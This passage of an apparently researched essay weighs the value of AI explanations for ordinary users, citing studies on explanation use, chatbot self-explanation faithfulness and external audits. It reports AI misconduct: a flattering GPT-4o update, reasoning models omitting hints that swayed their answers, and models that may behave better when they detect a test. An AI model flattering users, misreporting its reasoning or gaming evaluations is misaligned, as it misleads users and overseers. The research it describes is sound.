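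This reply assumes that people's biases are more independent than they are. People in one country read many of the same newspapers and went to similar schools, so their prejudices often don't cancel out either. But systems can add to people's biases instead of merely copying them. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people to judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants had a slight bias at first, which disappeared with practice. When they later saw a biased AI system's answers, they changed their minds in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their bias increased.

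Uniformity also makes some faults easier to correct. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, and nobody could correct a prejudice shared by a whole country that quickly. But people have to notice the fault first. If the April update had been only a little more flattering than the version before it, users would probably have liked it, the test results would have looked just as good, and OpenAI might have kept it.

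## Whether explanations would help ordinary users

Explaining a chatbot's answers may not help users who can't tell that it is flattering them. Many users may not want explanations, and those who read them may get no better at spotting mistakes. Other people might be able to protect users by understanding or testing the system for them, so users wouldn't have to read anything.

### What users say they want

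Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday systems whose mistakes have minor consequences. They interviewed 21 people, who tended to think that reading an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. In a second study, 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

This only partly supports the argument for tolerating opacity. People usually ask why when something seems odd, and hidden failures don't seem odd. Someone who hadn't noticed that their writing assistant kept suggesting arguments for one side would have had nothing to put in the diary. Asking has also become easier since 2012, because a chatbot's user can type "why?".

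People say they care more about explanations when more is at stake. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, 170 people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each of 20 AI systems to be explainable, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole, 3 for one that reports political news and 2 for one that organises photographs. Another study varied the stakes within the same use, such as deciding who gets a vaccine. Ratings were 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high, and about half a point higher when the system was allocating something scarce.

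Nussberger and colleagues then made people trade off explanations against accuracy. Participants set a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable system and a completely explainable but totally inaccurate one. On average, they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, even though they had also rated explanations most important in those cases. In the largest sample, of 1,344 Americans, the stakes had an extremely small effect on this preference.

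The slider's choice is unrealistic, since nobody wants a parole system that explains its decisions perfectly but is always wrong. It can't show whether people would give up two percentage points of accuracy for a clear explanation, which is closer to the choice companies face. Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organisation (*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*). People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. All four uses are serious, so the study provides little evidence about film suggestions. But it suggests that preferences depend on more than the size of the stakes, perhaps because patients mainly want the right diagnosis while rejected applicants also want to know the reason.

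Interviews better show what people might want instead of explanations. *Contextualizing User Perceptions about Biases for Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, Bi and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 24 users and 15 engineers about biased systems. The high-stakes cases were a credit limit, a hiring program and software for identifying criminals' faces. The low-stakes cases were image search, autocomplete and machine translation.

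One user thought people would start to ignore details about a system's data if they kept seeing them. Another didn't want her bank to tell her that it had refused her a credit card because she had changed jobs, since she would feel looked down on. CK, who went to court over a €10 phone contract, evidently did want an explanation. Some users wanted outside experts to examine the systems, or wanted to read other users' reviews. One wanted to know who owned a system and who would benefit from it. An engineer said that customers don't care why a model performs badly and just want a better one.

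A man in the same study said that when an image search gave him irrelevant results, he assumed he had used the wrong keywords. He thought this explained the results, so he had no reason to ask for an explanation.

The interviews can't show how common these views are. The interviewers also told people about the biases, which hardly ever happens in everyday use.

### Beer reviews and mazes

An explanation could still help people who hadn't asked for one. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this on tasks that people and an AI system did about equally well. In one task, people judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the system 84%. Some participants saw the system's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced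 the answer.

People who saw only the answer and the confidence figure got 89% right. Those who also saw the explanation got 88% right, which was not a significant difference. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was correct. This made them more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

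Suppose an explanation leads people to accept two more of every 100 right answers and 10.5 more of every 100 wrong ones. If the system is right 84% of the time, the gain is 0.84 × 2 and the loss is 0.16 × 10.5. Both equal 1.68 percentage points, so overall accuracy doesn't change. A company could truthfully report that its explanations did no harm on average, even though users accepted more of the system's mistakes.

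Bansal and colleagues found much the same with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the answer improved people's accuracy on these by 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and people learned to be wary. When the researchers asked people how they had used the explanations, only 5% of the replies they sampled mentioned checking the system's reasoning, and another 9% using the highlights to skim the text.

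Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result with mazes. They argue that people accept a system's wrong outputs partly because checking takes effort, so an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find a maze's exit, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some also saw the suggested path highlighted, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

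The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. But in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit alone takes a lot of work, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more answers right. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") helped less than a highlighted path. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for right answers.

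Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer experiment, suggest a way to reconcile these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If the path crosses a wall, users can see that the suggestion is wrong. But highlighting the word "delicious" doesn't let them verify that a beer review is positive, because the next sentence may criticize the beer.

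If Fok and Weld are right, some everyday explanations are much more useful than others. If a chatbot splits a restaurant bill and lists what each person ordered, the diners can see whether it left out a pudding. A chatbot might also recommend magnesium tablets because magnesium "supports healthy sleep", but that explanation doesn't help the user check the advice.

The mazes were also an unusually favourable case, because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible path. If a chatbot recommends the wrong pension, its argument may contain a mistake that only a pensions adviser would notice.

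### Reasons for an answer and causes of it

These experiments are weaker evidence about opacity than they seem, because many of the "explanations" did not describe what led a system to its output. For the mazes, the researchers generated both the suggestions and the paths, with no real AI involved. For the law school questions, a real network chose the answers, but one of the researchers wrote the explanations, using a test-preparation book. In both cases, participants got an argument for the answer, which they could have judged equally well whoever had written it.

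Most people who ask a chatbot "why?" probably want this kind of argument. Someone who asks why it changed "who" to "whom" wants a rule of grammar. Robbins gives the example of chess commentators who wonder about the idea behind a program's surprising move. They want to know what the move achieves, such as threatening two pieces at once, because that would help people play better and a description of the program's weights wouldn't.

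But sometimes a user needs to know what caused the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a noise in their car and mentions that their brother thinks it's a worn wheel bearing. The chatbot agrees and correctly explains that worn bearings hum. The user now believes that two independent sources agree. If the chatbot blamed the bearing only because the brother had, there is just one source, and the user can't tell this from the explanation.

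Fok and Weld's thesis therefore seems slightly too narrow. An explanation can also help by showing that an answer depends on the wrong thing, even if the user can't verify the answer itself. An explanation such as "I said it was the bearing because your brother did" would be very useful to this user, but only if it were true.

### When a chatbot explains itself

Chatbots readily explain their answers when users ask. Researchers call such an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what led to the output. There is little reason to expect chatbots' explanations to be faithful in general. A chatbot writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and its training favours explanations that people find convincing. Developers could hardly have trained it to describe its own computations correctly, because they mostly didn't know what those computations were.

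Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, the network did two calculations in parallel, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out that it had to end in 5. Together, these produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's writing, and had learned to add in a different way.

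Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning shows where the answer came from. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

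On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. This is uncomfortably close to the wheel bearing case, except that it involves a professor instead of the brother.

Later evidence is more encouraging for difficult problems. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, argued in August 2025 that Chen and colleagues' hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything about them. When METR tried hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, the written reasoning nearly always showed it doing so. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when a model needs it to reach the answer, and many everyday questions are probably too easy to require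 it.

In October 2025, Lindsey published a more direct test of whether models can report on their internal states. He inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked if it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that models have some access to their own states, but not enough for a user to rely on. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better.

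People also give unfaithful explanations. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A friend who explains why he prefers one hiking boot to another may be equally mistaken about what influenced him.

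The chatbot's user can at least test the explanation easily, by starting a new conversation and asking about the noise without mentioning the brother. If the chatbot then attributes the noise to the tyres, the brother's opinion may have influenced its first answer. The user might have to repeat the question a few times, because answers also vary by chance. This is much the same method that Chen and colleagues used, and it doesn't require access to the network.

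### A translation from a language nobody reads

Researchers could try to explain a network with separate tools instead of relying on the explanations it generates. Robbins objects that nobody can tell whether such explanations are correct. People use machine learning to detect patterns they can't put into words, he argues, so an explanation has to translate those patterns into human terms. Nobody can judge that translation without being able to read the network's patterns, which nobody can do, just as someone who doesn't know German can't judge whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German phrase.

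He makes a similar point about hiring programs. He says that using a tool to explain a program's choice is like asking an outside committee to guess what a hiring committee considered. The outsiders see the applications and the final choice but never speak to the people who made it.

However, people can test a translation without knowing the original language. If someone tells a visitor to Berlin that a sign means "mind the step", the visitor can look for a step. After ten correct translations, the visitor has good reason to trust the eleventh. Explanations of networks also yield predictions that can be tested. In the spider experiment, swapping the "spider" pattern for "ant" changed the answer as Gurnee and colleagues' translation predicted.

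Robbins's comparison with an outside committee fits tools that examine only a system's inputs and outputs. Experiments like the one with the spider are more like swapping a page of the hiring committee's notes during the meeting and seeing whether the committee chooses someone else.

These tests don't completely answer Robbins. The swap showed that the "spider" pattern mattered, but it didn't rule out other influences. A hiring program might use years of experience, as stated in its explanation, but also a combination of address and hobbies that stands in for race and that nobody has thought to look for. A failed test can also mislead, since another part of the network may compensate for the change. The change may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so its response may not show how it usually works.

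An explanation can be useful without being completely accurate, though. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people can understand a system through a simplified model that is partly false, as scientists often do. The map of the London Underground gets most distances wrong but still helps passengers find their way. Robbins accepts a similar point about research. If a tool suggests that a program recognises skin cancer by an unexpected feature of a mole, researchers can investigate that feature even if the tool's description of the program is imperfect.

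In both cases, people can find out if they have been misled. The passenger ends up at the wrong station, or the researchers find that the feature has nothing to do with cancer. But a user who reads why a chatbot recommended a particular pension may not find out for decades. Even specialists can struggle with such explanations. Robbins cites a study in which people with advanced knowledge of machine learning used SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. They found its explanations confusing and did no better than without them.

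So Robbins seems right about most explanations an ordinary user would see, because the user can't test them. He is wrong that nobody can test an explanation, but those who can are mostly researchers with access to the network.

### Food inspectors and crash tests

Ordinary users rely on specialists for many other products. Few diners know how salmonella grows, but they can eat chicken in a restaurant because other people do. An inspector who finds a fridge too warm learns something about every dish in it, because microbiologists understand how temperature affects bacteria. Car buyers can look up a crash-test rating without learning how the frame absorbs an impact, and the result of crashing one car is informative about thousands of others built to the same design.

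In the Brookings article *Explainability won't save AI*, the researcher Jessica Newman cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations, most of which used explanations mainly to help their own engineers find faults. She thinks companies should pay more attention to what users need, but argues that users shouldn't have to decide whether a system is good enough or force a company to change it. She calls for independent audits and better liability rules.

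One of her examples shows why an explanation may not be enough. In 2020, students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly according to their schools' past results. They understood this well enough to protest, but they needed the government to correct their grades.

Testing can also give false reassurance. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring the exhaust during normal driving, without understanding the software.

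A language model could create a similar problem without anyone intending it. Models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test, and one that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would get a misleadingly good score. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. Testers could also try to make their questions more realistic, but they might not know whether they had succeeded without examining the network's internals.

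### Links, confidence figures and shared complaints

Some protections work even if nobody understands the network. A source link, for example, makes an answer faster to check, but only for users who open it. The link doesn't show what led to the answer, and a program may even find the source after writing the answer. In the earlier example, a two-minute check cost £0.40 and saved £0.36 on average, so it wasn't worth making. If a link opened at the relevant sentence and reduced the check to 20 seconds, the cost would fall to about £0.07. Checking every answer would then be worthwhile, provided that the source is as reliable as one the user would have found.

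Confidence figures could help users decide which links to open. In the beer experiment, the system misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews, and 7 of those were among the 25 it was least confident about. Someone who carefully read only those 25 could therefore have caught nearly all of its errors, but would have missed the eighth, which the system got wrong despite being more confident. A chatbot's confidence may not separate good answers from bad ones so well, since it handles many more kinds of question.

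Users can also find faults by comparing what they see. Hong Shen and colleagues call this "everyday algorithm auditing" in a 2021 paper. One of their cases is the program Twitter used to crop photographs for previews. In 2020, some users suspected that it favoured white faces. Without access to the network, they tested it by posting tall images with a white person's face at one end and a Black person's at the other, and they could all see which face appeared in the preview.

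Twitter then ran its own tests and reported in 2021 that the program favoured white people over Black people by 4% relative to equal treatment. The company moved away from automatic cropping, so it could solve the problem without finding out exactly why the network preferred some faces.

This would be harder with a chatbot because its conversations, unlike Twitter's previews, are usually private. The two flatmates who asked who was right about the washing-up would notice the flattery only if they showed each other the replies. Independent testers can make such comparisons on a large scale without waiting for users to become suspicious. They could also publish separate scores for different kinds of question, much as crash tests give separate results for front and side impacts. None of this requires a less opaque network, but the testers would still have to think of the right questions.

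Removing a fault from a chatbot is also harder than stopping the cropping of photographs. OpenAI could withdraw a bad update because it had an earlier version to return to. If the earlier version has the same fault, developers have to change the network, which is easier if they know what caused the fault.

Car recalls show how much difference knowing the cause of a fault can make. When Takata airbags began to explode and injure people, investigators found that years of heat and humidity had damaged the chemical that inflated them. American regulators could then prioritize older cars in hot, humid states. Drivers in Florida benefited even if they knew nothing about the chemistry. When developers discover that their chatbot has given a dangerous answer about bleach, they can rarely narrow the search for similar failures in this way.
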